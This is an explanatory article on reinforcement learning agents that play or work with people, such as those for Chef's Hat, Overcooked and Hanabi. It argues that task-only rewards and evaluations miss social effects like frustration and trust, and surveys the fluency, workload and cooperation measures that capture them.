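# Social effects of reinforcement learning agents that task-only training and evaluation miss

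## Reinforcement learning with a person in the loop

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The agent may be a card-playing program, a robot that hands over tools or a chat assistant, and the reward is a number it receives after each action. Developers usually tie the reward to a task, such as winning a game, and then judge the trained agent by how well it does the task. Many of these agents go on to play, work or talk with people, who may come to trust the agent, get annoyed with it, put in less effort or leave. These are social effects, which are changes in what a person feels, believes or does because of the agent's behaviour. A task score reflects them only when they affect how well the agent does the task.

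### How an agent learns to win a card game

Chef's Hat is a four-player card game made for studies of people playing with each other and with robots. Each player starts with 17 ingredient cards and tries to get rid of them by placing them on a shared pizza. The first to run out of cards gets three points, the second two, the third one and the last none. The first player to reach 15 points wins. Researchers still use the game. *Reading the Table* (Gäde, Kerzel and colleagues, 2026) presents a vision system that lets a humanoid robot recognise the cards on the table, a step towards a robot that plays against people. The paper describes the game as meant to be sociable, with friendly banter and guesses about what the others hold.

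*Incorporating Rivalry in Reinforcement Learning for a Competitive Game* (Barros, Tanevska and colleagues, 2020) describes how to train agents for a competitive card game. On its turn, the agent observes a state, which consists of the cards on the board and in its own hand. It then picks an action, either one of 199 possible discards or a pass. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The reward function, a formula written by the developers, gives the agent 1 if the action wins the match and −0.01 otherwise. The return is the sum of these rewards over a match. An agent that wins with its twelfth action has a return of 1 − 11 × 0.01 = 0.89, and one that needs twenty actions gets 0.81. An agent that acts twelve times and loses gets −0.12.

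Often developers make later rewards count for less. Akalin and Loutfi (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, give the general formula for the return from time *t* onwards:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

Here R is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Setting γ to 1 gives the plain sum above. If γ is 0.9, a win on the twelfth action is worth only about 0.31 when the agent makes its first move.

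Learning means shifting the policy towards actions that bring a higher return. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s*. After each move it corrects the estimate, by a rule that Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, writes as follows:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

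The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, *r* is the reward just received, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimated value of any action in the next state. Suppose the agent values a discard at 0.40, receives a reward of −0.01 for it, and reaches a state where its best option is valued at 0.60. With α at 0.1 and γ at 1, the discard's estimated value rises to 0.419. Over many thousands of moves, discards that tend to lead to wins end up with high values, and the agent picks them.

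Barros and colleagues planned to train their agents first against opponents that move at random and then against copies of themselves (self-play). They would pick the best version by counting victories. No person is involved in training or selection, and an agent that wins gets the same return whether its opponents enjoy its way of winning or find it maddening.

There was already some evidence from earlier work on the game that agents with equal scores might differ. Agents trained with deep Q-learning and proximal policy optimisation won about equally often, but the deep Q-learning agent's estimates of its own prospects peaked near the end of a game and the other agent's near the beginning. Barros and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of different strategies. The evidence is weak because opponents never see those estimates, but it is a reason to ask opponents about the agents.

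### Teacher, teammate, opponent, user

Every RL system depends on people to pick the problem, write the reward function, decide when to deploy the agent and maintain it afterwards, as Taylor (2023) points out in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*. A human partner, by contrast, plays, works or talks with the agent itself. Taylor explicitly leaves such teams of humans and agents aside. Interactive RL, in the broad sense, is RL that includes a human partner, who can take several roles.

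Akalin and Loutfi reserve the term "interactive reinforcement learning" for cases where an agent learns from a teacher's feedback. The feedback may be explicit, such as a button press or a touch on the robot's sensors, or implicit, such as a smile that a camera picks up. Teachers give less feedback as training goes on, because of boredom or fatigue, and they tend to give more reward than punishment. They also respond to how the learner behaves. For example, people training a robot called Leonardo waited for it to make eye contact before they went on.

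A teammate shares a task with the agent. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) distinguishes oversight, where the person watches or instructs the agent, from support, where the person does the task and the agent assists. In what it calls cooperation, the person and the agent act in the same environment and need each other. An opponent wants the agent to lose, but still counts as a partner for the study of social effects, because opponents also get bored, frustrated or keen. A user is someone the agent serves, such as a patient whom a robot coaches through exercises.

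A robot's users can also be its teachers without meaning to be. In one experiment that Akalin and Loutfi describe, a robot called Robovie II adjusted how close it stood to people, how much eye contact it made and how fast it moved. Its reward was based on two signs of discomfort, how much people shifted their bodies and how long they gazed at the robot, and it learned to keep both low.

### Three kinds of measure

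Researchers can measure the results of an interaction in three ways. Task measures record how well the task went, such as score, wins or time. Self-report measures record what partners say about the agent or the interaction, usually on a rating scale. Behavioural measures record what partners do, such as quitting, predicting the agent's next move correctly or getting in its way. *Coordination with Humans via Strategy Matching* (2022), a study of people working alongside an agent, used all three. It scored the teams' task performance, timed how long each partner stood idle and how long both worked at once, and asked participants to rate the team's fluency and the agent's predictability on five-point scales.

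Using more than one kind of measure is worthwhile because they can give different results. In *Optometrist's Algorithm for Personalizing Robot-Human Handovers* (2023), researchers let people tune how a robot passed them objects. Tuning significantly reduced handover delays, and participants rated the handovers as highly fluent. But how much a participant's delays shrank had almost no correlation with how fluent they found the handover (−0.09). The timings alone would not have shown that some participants could not feel the improvement.

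*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) groups measures by whether they cover a team's task performance, outcomes for the person (such as mental effort, learning and a sense of control), or the fluency of the collaboration (such as turn-taking and recovery from misunderstandings). This is a good checklist of what to measure, but it doesn't specify how. For example, reliance on an AI system, which is on the list, could be measured with a questionnaire about trust or by counting how often people accept wrong advice, and the two results may not agree.

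The word "objective" causes confusion here. As a noun it means the goal that an agent optimises, so a robot with two objectives might pursue both task efficiency and user satisfaction. As an adjective it describes a measure that does not depend on anyone's opinion, but authors disagree about how much human involvement such a measure can have. Gyevnar and Towers count observed human behaviour as objective, including how accurately people predict an agent's next action. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for explanation methods, defines objective evaluation as "independent of human assessment", and *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise restricts it to things like the agent's actions and rewards. A prediction test with a hundred participants would therefore be objective for Gyevnar and Towers but probably subjective for the other two. Barros and colleagues use the word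 even more loosely. They call their rivalry score, which they add to an agent's reward, an "objective human-centered metric", although it incorporates questionnaire answers. Describing measures as "task", "self-report" or "behavioural" avoids the confusion.

### The complaint

Pablo Barros, Ana Tanevska, Özge Yalçın and Alessandra Sciutti began their 2020 preregistration (a study plan published before the data come in) by arguing that developers who optimise an agent through RL usually overlook the social side of interaction. They wrote that the common measures of success are whether the agent solved the task in fewer steps or reached intermediate goals fixed in advance. Even when the agent's whole purpose is to interact with people, they added, evaluators look mostly at performance. The full study, Barros and colleagues (2022), has the same title and repeats this criticism almost word for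 word.

More specifically, Barros and colleagues objected that studies involving people mostly judge the embodied interaction, meaning how a robot moves, gestures or talks, and neglect the decision-making that the agent has learned. If a robot had a likeable face but an infuriating way of playing, a questionnaire about "the robot" would blend the two. They therefore had participants play the card game Chef's Hat through a web page, without a robot, against agents that differed only in how they played.

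They saw the same neglect in explainable reinforcement learning (XRL), methods that make an RL agent's decisions understandable to people. Some produce a policy that people can read directly, such as a decision tree, while others explain an opaque policy after training.

The complaint conflates three claims: that social effects are not rewarded, not measured, and not explained. It is possible to accept one and reject another, and each is supported by a different kind of evidence.

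It is easy to check whether an agent's reward includes a social effect, because the reward function is written down. The Chef's Hat agents trained only to win had no such reward, but some other RL agents do. Robovie II's reward consisted only of signs of discomfort, and Akalin and Loutfi's table of interactive methods has seven more entries in which the reward draws on users' engagement, emotional cues, or laughter and smiles. Their survey covers only physical social robots with human input, where such rewards would be expected, so it provides little evidence of how common they are elsewhere.

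Published studies seldom measure the social effects of reinforcement learning agents. In a survey of social robots, Akalin and Loutfi found that accumulated reward was the most common way to evaluate learning. Several studies showed only how the learning progressed and did not mention how a participant would perceive the result, though others used questionnaires or timed the interaction. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar complaint about AI evaluation in general, where benchmarks compare a lone system with a lone human. They concede that one reason is that recruiting and measuring people is slow and expensive. Barros and colleagues also say that evaluators look mostly at performance, but they did no count of their own and cite only one paper, on assistive robots.

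The claim that research on explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) neglects social effects is the hardest to assess. Gyevnar and Towers write that XRL research "routinely does not consult humans" when it evaluates explanations, but this concerns who tests the explanations, and a method could pass every test with human participants without addressing social effects. Barros and colleagues cite two XRL papers as examples of the neglect, yet one of them, by Prashan Madumal and colleagues, did test people. Gyevnar and Towers use it to illustrate how to measure whether users can predict an agent's next action. The gap therefore has more to do with what the explanations are about than with a lack of participants. Saulières, who reviews more than 250 papers, sorts the methods by whether they explain an agent's policy, a particular sequence of its interactions with the environment, or a single action.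 No category is dedicated to how an agent's way of playing affects human players.

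## Why reward functions leave the human partner out

Developers can, without deciding to, ignore the people an agent will play with. This happens as they write a reward function, pick partners for training and run an algorithm that maximises the return, each for good practical reasons.

### Writing the reward

In the 2020 design for Chef's Hat, an agent received a reward of 1 for a winning action and −0.01 for any other. The rewards are similar in two cooperative games that researchers often use to study teams of people and agents.

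*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. Each soup they serve earns both players 20 points. To speed up training, Carroll and colleagues also gave agents small bonuses for putting an onion in the pot, fetching a dish while a soup was cooking and picking up the soup, then gradually shrank these bonuses to zero. So developers do reward things other than the score, but they do it to help agents learn to score. A penalty for blocking the other cook's way would have been about as easy to program.

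The other is Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a test for AI. The team tries to build five stacks, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5. On a turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of eight shared tokens to give a hint, which points out all of a teammate's cards of one colour or one rank. The team starts with three lives and loses one for each wrongly played card. It scores a point for each card on the stacks, up to 25. The official rules give it zero if it loses all its lives, though many researchers let it keep its points. An agent's return is this final score.

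All three games already define success in a way that a program can compute automatically. Bard and colleagues like games for this reason, calling them "sophisticated yet well-defined challenges". Akalin and Loutfi say the goal in social robotics is much less clear than in Atari games or Go. A developer who wanted to reward an agent for not exasperating its teammate would have to define exasperation, find a way to detect it and decide how many soups the team should give up to avoid it.

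The division of labour makes it even less likely that a reward function will account for the human partner. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) splits the making of an agent into development, learning, evaluation and deployment. Machine learning specialists construct the reward function in the first phase, and end users become involved in the last. Developers can go back and revise the reward, but a good score gives them no reason to.

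### Choosing training partners

RL agents need a lot of practice. For the smallest Overcooked kitchen, Carroll and colleagues trained each agent in one of their methods for 8 million time steps, or 20,000 games of 400 steps. They collected about 18,000 time steps of people playing with each other in each kitchen. People also get tired and lose interest, which Akalin and Loutfi list among the drawbacks of learning directly from users.

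Developers therefore mostly train agents with simulated partners, for instance in self-play. A developer can count how often the agent bumps into its copy, but there is no annoyance to record. Making the simulated partner more like a person does not solve this. Carroll and colleagues also trained partners by behaviour cloning, in which a model learns from recorded games to predict a person's next action. The recordings contain only game states and moves, so the clone reproduces some of what people do in a kitchen but nothing of what they think about the other cook, and it never quits the game.

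Self-play came to these games from competitive ones, where it had worked very well. Bard and colleagues explain why. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent that finds any equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating) is guaranteed a minimum result against every opponent. If the opponent makes a mistake, the agent may do even better. In a small example from Carroll and colleagues, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7 because a person makes a mistake. In their cooperative version, the agent tries for 8 points, which requires the person's help, but the person chooses differently and both get 1.

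Self-play does not account for the human player. This omission affects scores in cooperative games, where researchers noticed it and began working on it, but it does not affect scores in competitive games.

Researchers also want scores they can compare across laboratories, which gives them another reason to leave people out of evaluation. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) set up the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* because testing Hanabi agents with people is expensive and hard to reproduce. They trained stand-ins for human players on more than 100,000 two-player games from a Hanabi website and a smaller set of three-player games, then improved them with RL while penalising departures from human-like play. Entrants' agents play 1,000 games with these stand-ins, and a leaderboard lists the mean and median scores. An optional second part tests how well an agent predicts people's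 moves. The challenge does not test how well people can predict the agent's moves, and the stand-ins could not provide that information.

### Private conventions and the Other-Play objective

Two copies of an agent that train together can develop an arbitrary code. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a Hanabi agent that hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card". An agent from a separate training run, using the same method, took that hint to mean "play your second card". Agents trained this way averaged 23.97 points out of 25 when playing with themselves, but 2.52 when paired with separately trained agents (cross-play).

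Other-Play was designed to prevent such private conventions. Ordinary self-play looks for the policy π\* that satisfies

π\* = arg max J(π¹, π²)

where J is the expected return when the first player follows π¹ and the second follows π². Other-Play replaces this with

π\* = arg max E_φ [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

Here φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as any reshuffling of the five colours in Hanabi, since the rules treat them all alike. φ(π²) is the second player's policy relabelled by φ, and E_φ is the average over all such relabellings. In practice, each player sees the colours shuffled in its own way in every training game. A code like "red means play your newest card" then fails, because one player's red may be the other's blue, but a code that treats all colours alike still works.

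Hu and colleagues explain the idea with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one, and they earn a reward only if they pick the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Self-play agents learn to pick the same one of the nine, which always works with a copy, but two agents trained separately will match about one time in nine, for an expected reward of 0.11. Other-Play treats the nine identical levers as interchangeable, so the best choice is the tenth, and both strangers get 0.9.

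In Hanabi, adding Other-Play raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Adding an extra training task, in which the agent predicts whether its cards are playable, raised the score further to 22.07. Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 people from a board game club, each of whom played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. The average score was 15.75 with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Teams lost all their lives in 45% of the Other-Play games and 85% of the self-play games.

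That is a real gain for the people involved, who presumably disliked losing 85% of their games. But Other-Play only changes who the second player is, and the objective J is still the expected score. One of the trained agents used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", a code that treats all colours alike and that no newcomer would guess. The test with the board game club reported scores and lost games but not the players' opinions. When other researchers later asked people to rate an Other-Play agent as a teammate, its score predicted their ratings poorly.

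Later work has kept the same target. Other-Play requires developers to know the game's symmetries in advance, so Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, tried a simpler method. They gave agents a larger bonus for keeping their choices random during training, which steers separate runs towards compatible conventions, and set a new record for cross-play in Hanabi. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether Other-Play agents still cooperate when their developers have programmed the method slightly differently. They do, averaging 4.85 points in the game Yokai, compared with 4.89 for agents from the same program. Wolski and colleagues state the field's goal as finding algorithms that maximise the average cross-play score.

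Even researchers who recognize that task rewards leave out the human partner tend to go back to optimizing task performance. In *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) object that rewards for finishing the task fail to reflect a partner's preferences. They add a second reward for developing clearly different skills, so that the agent can switch between them to suit its partner. This may well make the agent more accommodating, but the stated objective is high returns with new partners, and the added reward does not depend on whether those partners like how the agent behaves.

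Evaluation has gone further than training in accounting for the human partner. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people played Overcooked with agents trained with six different methods and answered questions about their experience with each. They answered after the agents had been trained, so their answers did not affect what the agents learned.

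### What the return cannot tell apart

Two policies can earn the same return even if one is much more frustrating for people to work with. The training algorithm adjusts the policy using rewards alone, so it doesn't steer the agent toward the less frustrating one. Which one the agent learns depends on chance factors such as its random starting point.

A likely example comes from the game Overcooked, where one kitchen is a ring. Two copies of an agent can do equally well going clockwise or anticlockwise, as long as both go the same way. Carroll and colleagues observed that self-play agents usually expected one direction for a given part of the task. People had no such preference, so they often collided with the agent, which kept pushing until the person gave way.

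If two behaviours differ even slightly in return, the algorithm will favour the one with the higher return, however much worse it is for the partner. In the smallest kitchen, self-play agents always delivered soup by a route that was one move shorter than the alternative, even when a person stood in the way. People learned to step aside. These informal observations point to a general problem with using the score as a proxy for the partner's experience. When people adapt to an awkward agent, the score recovers but does not reflect the extra work they do.

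The partner's experience can also affect the score later on, after the point where the developer stops counting. Take an invented example. Agent A earns 15 points a game, and after each game its partner comes back for another with probability 0.5. Agent B earns 14 points a game, and its partner comes back with probability 0.9. The expected totals are:

A: 15 + 15 × 0.5 + 15 × 0.5² + … = 15 / (1 − 0.5) = 30

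B: 14 + 14 × 0.9 + 14 × 0.9² + … = 14 / (1 − 0.9) = 140

A's partner plays two games on average and B's plays ten. But if the return covers only a single game, A's return is 15 and B's is 14, so training favours A.

A developer could fix this by extending the return over many games. If each game counts γ times as much as the one before it, the totals become 15 / (1 − 0.5γ) and 14 / (1 − 0.9γ). B has the higher total once γ exceeds about 0.15, so the developer would need to give future games only a little weight to choose B.

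But this doesn't work with simulated partners. A copy always turns up for the next game, so both probabilities are 1 and A wins at every value of γ. To learn that B is better, the developer needs data on real people leaving. Even then, coming back is an imperfect sign that someone had a good time, since people also return out of habit or because they have no alternative.

### When a person gives the reward

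Letting the partner give the reward may not solve the problem. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, studied how people give rewards. Eighteen participants tried to teach Sophie, a simulated kitchen robot that used Q-learning, to bake a cake, and all but one succeeded. At any moment, a participant could drag the mouse up or down to send a reward between −1 and 1, and could click on an object to show what the reward was about. Participants earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could bake unaided after training.

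The algorithm assumes that rewards are plain feedback, but participants also used them to give hints and perhaps encouragement. Although the instructions described the messages as feedback, 15 of the 18 participants rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf, which only makes sense as a hint to pick it up. On average, 69.8% of rewards were positive, and most participants gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still performing badly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people either wanted to encourage the robot or stopped sending negative messages because they saw no reaction to them. Participants also sent more rewards per action as training went on, apparently because they realized their feedback was helping.

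So people treat the exchange as a social one, but the Q-learning rule uses every message as the number *r*, a rating of what Sophie has just done. More importantly, the rating is about the cake and doesn't measure how the participant is getting on. A participant who is very bored but wants the $10 will still reward Sophie for putting flour in the bowl.

Reward functions typically seem to leave the human partner out. Akalin and Loutfi's survey found that when people give robots explicit feedback, the main purpose is generally to teach the robot to do something. In a follow-up, Thomaz and Breazeal made Sophie respond to a negative reward by undoing its last action. This would presumably also make Sophie less frustrating to teach, but the benefits the survey reports are that it needed fewer attempts and failed less often.

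### Rewards built on social signals

Social robotics is the exception, because its researchers often build the reward from implicit feedback. Akalin and Loutfi describe many examples. A robot called Reeti told jokes, pulled faces and made sounds, and its reward was based on how much the listener laughed and smiled. iCat, a chess companion for children, chose among ways of being supportive, and its reward was the change in the estimated probability that the child was in a good mood. Tega helped young children learn a language, and its reward was a weighted sum of how engaged a child appeared and how much the child had learned.

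One way to see how these researchers trade off social effects against the task is to look at the reward of a robot bartender. For each customer, it was

R = 350 × TC − 2 × W − TO − SP

TC is 1 if the robot has served the customer and 0 otherwise. W is 1 if the customer is ready to order and the robot is not attending to them, and TO is 1 if the customer is dealing with the robot but does not have a drink yet. SP stands for social penalties, such as for turning to someone else while the customer is still talking. The reward function does penalize rudeness, but the large coefficient on TC makes serving the customer the clear priority.

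These robots had much less to learn than game agents do, so their developers could use people's reactions as rewards when the developers of game agents did not. A robot called ARIO had six ways of getting the attention of someone who was reading, and it settled on a policy after two hours of interaction, whereas an agent in Chef's Hat chooses among 200 actions. But Akalin and Loutfi warn that reactions picked up by cameras and microphones are noisy and change slowly, so a robot may go a long time without any informative reward. The robot also learns to produce whatever the software counts as a smile, including polite ones.

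Task rewards are common even in this field, making up 16 of the 46 entries in the survey's tables. Some of the robots trained with them behave very socially. One robot exercise coach varied how close it stood, how fast it moved and what it said to match the user's personality, but its reward was the number of exercises the user completed. That reward would have risen even if users disliked the matched robot and exercised harder to finish with it sooner.

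### When the score is what the partner wants

There is a serious defence of task rewards. Someone who plays Hanabi is trying to score 25, and the agent is trained to do the same. An agent that plays well helps its teammate reach that goal, and one that loses most of its games will annoy people however considerate it is. The score is also exact, whereas any measure of enjoyment is noisy and might reward the wrong thing. On this view, the task reward is the right default, and anyone who wants to add to it should have to show that the score misses something.

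This argument is convincing if the teammate cares only about the score and the developer measures the score with people like that teammate. But even in very simple games, people may care about other things. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) uses a version of Overcooked with both onions and tomatoes. In one kitchen, tomato soup takes many extra moves, so agents trained on the score learn to make only onion soup. A person who dislikes onions might reasonably collect tomatoes instead. When an agent trained with a varied set of self-play partners was paired with such a player, it ruined the tomato soup. More practice with high-scoring partners would not have helped, because those partners make only onion soup.

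That player is hypothetical, but real participants also had other aims. Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people online to play Overcooked and measured the average reward. In many games, the person made no real effort to cook and mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see how it would react. Carroll and colleagues removed these games before their main analysis, which was reasonable for a study of coordination but meant that they measured success only among people who were trying to cook.

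In competitive games such as Chef's Hat, the agent's reward cannot stand in for what the human player wants, because the agent's win is the player's loss. People still choose to play against strong opponents, but the agent's reward leaves out what they hope to get from the game, such as a close match or someone worth beating.

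## What success metrics count, and how the partner's side can be measured

Developers who leave the human partner out of the reward can still study that partner after training. They can have people play with the finished agent and record both the team's score and how the game went for them. Studies differ widely in how much of this they include.

### What recent studies record

Four papers from 2026 propose new ways to train agents for the cooking game Overcooked and test them with human players. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, in *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, reported only the team's reward from the games with people. Kang, Lee and colleagues, in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, also counted collisions between the person and the agent. Wang, Chuang and colleagues, in *CooT*, had people pick the best agent, and *Unifying Partner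 and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* asked its players about frustration.

| Study | People | Play | What it reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmad and colleagues | 25 recruited, 19 analysed | Two 20-minute episodes, one per agent | Team reward |
| Kang and colleagues | 40 | 60-second episodes | Team score, collisions per delivery, one rating of fluency |
| Wang and colleagues | 36 | 32 rounds, 8 with each agent | Team reward, ratings of collaboration and adaptivity, choice of best agent, written comments |
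| *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity* | 73 | 200 time steps with each agent | Team reward, ratings that included adaptability, frustration and interference |

This sample shows how much practice varies but not how common each approach is. Some evaluations, such as the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, replace people with simulated players.

Robotics research also seems to focus on task performance, even when the robots learn from the people they work with. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reviewed studies of such robots, and most reported only how well the robot did its task. One study measured trust, one measured perceived safety, and a few looked at user experience.

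In all four Overcooked papers, the new agent earned the highest team reward with people, and in the three that asked for opinions, it also got the best ratings. The ratings still add information, because they can rank the other agents differently than the rewards do. Wang and colleagues compared their agent with three others. Teams with an agent that imitated recorded play averaged 51.0 points, and participants rated the collaboration at 2.0. Teams with an agent trained on a deliberately varied population of partners averaged slightly more, at 53.0 points, but participants rated that collaboration much higher, at 3.4. A third agent, trained with partners that had hidden preferences, earned only 40.5 points but got a better collaboration rating (2.7) than the imitator.

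### Fluency scales

Fluency is how smoothly a team's actions fit together. The roboticist Guy Hoffman set out widely used measures of it in 2019, and *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions* (Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues, 2023) describes and tests them. Some measure how long the person is idle, how long the robot is idle, and how long both work at once. Another, the functional delay, is the time from one partner finishing a step to the other starting the next, and it is negative if the steps overlap.

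The rest are questionnaire items. In the eight-item version that Weiss and colleagues used, people rate how far they agree that the team worked fluently together, that the robot contributed to the fluency, and that it was trustworthy, committed to the team's success and important to it. They also rate whether the human was the most important member of the team, and whether the robot was unintelligent and uncooperative. Researchers reverse the scores for the last two items.

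Hoffman checked the timings against the ratings by showing people simulations of a person and a robot taking turns. Human idle time and functional delay correlated with how fluent the team looked, while robot idle time and simultaneous work did not. Surprisingly, teams looked more fluent when the person was idle for longer. Hoffman speculated that viewers saw the idle time as a chance for the person to rest.

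Weiss and colleagues repeated the test with videos of a real robot, using about 50 viewers for each timing. Most ratings barely changed. The clearest exception was that viewers agreed more that the team worked fluently together when the partners worked simultaneously for 49% of the time than for 28%. The null results are hard to interpret because some of the videos differed so little. In the videos that varied human idle time, the person was idle for between 73% and 86% of the task, a difference viewers might not notice. The viewers in both studies also didn't do the task themselves, and watching someone wait for a robot is probably less annoying than waiting for it.

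The wording also varies between studies. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) used Hoffman's longer questionnaire for a software agent, changing "robot" to "agent" throughout and adding an item about having to take charge to make the team perform well. Kang and colleagues instead used a single seven-point rating of fluency. These changes are reasonable, but two papers that report "fluency" may not be reporting the same thing.

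Even a well-known scale is of little use for comparisons if earlier researchers used a different one. *Learning to Plan in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) compared a robot trained with RL to an older system. The new robot had a higher success rate (96.0% versus 85.7%) and needed fewer moves per interaction on average (12.6 versus 15.6). Participants also rated its responsiveness at 6.03 out of 7 and their comfort at 5.73. But the study of the older system had reported only an overall quality score, so nobody can tell whether comfort improved.

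### Workload and trust

The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, is a questionnaire about how demanding a task was. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, and researchers combine the answers into a score from 0 to 100.

*Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration Through Off-Policy Evaluation* (Singh, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) used it alongside questions on trust and fluency. The 19 participants had to track a moving target, watch gauges, balance fuel tanks and answer radio instructions, all at once, while an agent took over one task at a time. Everyone did one 52.5-minute session with a rule-based agent. In the other session, about half worked with an RL agent and the rest with a version that kept learning as they worked (fine-tuning).

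Overall workload was 55.8 with the RL agent, 61.4 with the rule-based agent and 65.2 with the fine-tuned one. The separate items are more informative about social effects, because the overall score doesn't show which kinds of workload differ. People reported more effort with the fine-tuned agent than with the rule-based one (74.5 against 65.5), but almost the same frustration (48.0 against 48.9).

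A workload score also covers the whole situation, so someone who reports high frustration may be annoyed with the agent, the joystick or their own mistakes. A low score could mean that the agent helped, that it took over everything interesting, or that the person stopped trying.

Trust is harder to pin down. Singh and colleagues asked about it after each 7.5-minute stretch of work, and again with a longer questionnaire after the session. They did the same for fluency. The two sets of answers favoured different agents:

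| Rating | Rule-based | RL | Fine-tuned RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the session: trust in the robot teammate (1–5) | 3.04 | 3.54 | 3.20 |
| Afterwards: "I trust the AI" (1–5) | 3.42 | 3.33 | 3.4 |
| Afterwards: "The AI works reliably" (1–5) | 3.52 | 3.11 | 3.9 |
| During the session: worked together smoothly and efficiently (1–5) | 3.09 | 3.40 | 3.06 |
| Afterwards: the team worked fluently together (1–7) | 4.68 | 4.55 | 5.2 |

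Using only the ratings from during the session would have favored the RL agent, while using only the later questionnaires would probably have favored the fine-tuned agent. The same people gave both sets of ratings, so differences between the groups alone cannot explain the switch. Timing and wording may both matter, and so may chance, because each of the two RL agents had only about half of the 19 participants.

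Some items on the trust questionnaire measure the person more than the agent. One item is the statement that people should be careful with unfamiliar automated systems, and average agreement was above 4 out of 5 whichever agent people had used. People may also trust an agent more than it deserves. They rated the fine-tuned agent as the most reliable, yet they missed 27% of the gauge and light failures with its help, compared with 16% with the RL agent's. They missed fewer radio instructions with the fine-tuned agent, so the rating had some basis, but a trust score alone doesn't show whether the trust is deserved.

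Some researchers ask about warmth (whether someone means well) and competence (whether they are able), two dimensions on which people judge each other. *Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (2025), a study of people carrying an object with a robot, measured both, along with discomfort. Participants rated how strongly they associated the robot with each of 18 words, on a scale from 1 to 9. Separate ratings can show that a partner seems capable but hostile, which a single question about trust might miss.

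### Behavioural measures

Researchers can also measure friction by observing behavior, which doesn't rely on anyone's memory or politeness. Kang and colleagues divided the number of collisions between the person and the agent by the number of deliveries. But this measure also depends on the score. If two teams each collide ten times, and one delivers five soups while the other delivers ten, the first team's rate is twice as high, even though the players got in each other's way equally often. Collisions per minute would avoid this problem.

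Behaviour also needs interpretation. A person who stands still may be resting, as Hoffman suggested, or stuck behind the agent. A log of positions can show that the agent blocked the person, but not whether the person minded.

Quitting is a more informative behaviour, but studies often discard the data on it. Ahmad and colleagues recruited 25 people and excluded the six who did not complete both episodes. This is normal practice, and people drop out of online studies for many reasons. But it would have been useful to know if four or five of the six had quit while playing with the same agent.

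Other behavioural measures include how well people predict an agent's next move, which is used to test explanations, and which partner they choose when given the option. Wang and colleagues came close to measuring partner choice by asking participants to name the best of four agents, and 18 of the 36 named the new one. However, naming a favourite does not commit anyone to another game.

### Two new scales for cooperation

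Most of these instruments were made for robots or for machinery in general. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) introduces two questionnaires specifically about cooperating with an AI system.

The Perceived Cooperativity Scale (PCS) measures how people perceive their partner's behaviour during one stretch of joint work. Its items come from a theory that lists eight qualities of a good partner, such as making intentions obvious, being dependable and accepting direction. Each item starts with "I had the feeling that", because people have to infer most of these qualities from behaviour.

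The Teaming Perception Scale (TPS) measures the sense of being a team. It has three statements about the team ("The agent and I were a team"), three about the self ("I supported the agent") and three about the partner ("The agent supported me"). People rate the statements on both scales from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree). A second version of each scale replaces "the agent" with "the person", so researchers can compare AI partners with human ones.

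Attig and colleagues tried the scales in three studies with 409 participants in total:

- In the first, 94 students played the cooperative card game Hanabi with a person and with two artificial agents.
- In the second, 182 people recruited online checked encyclopedia articles for errors with four versions of a chatbot. One version just helped, one also supplied sources, one also simplified the text without being asked, and one failed to help with the errors.
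- In the third, 133 drivers of electric cars rated the Tesla trip planner. They answered only the PCS, because a route planner has too little agency to be a teammate.

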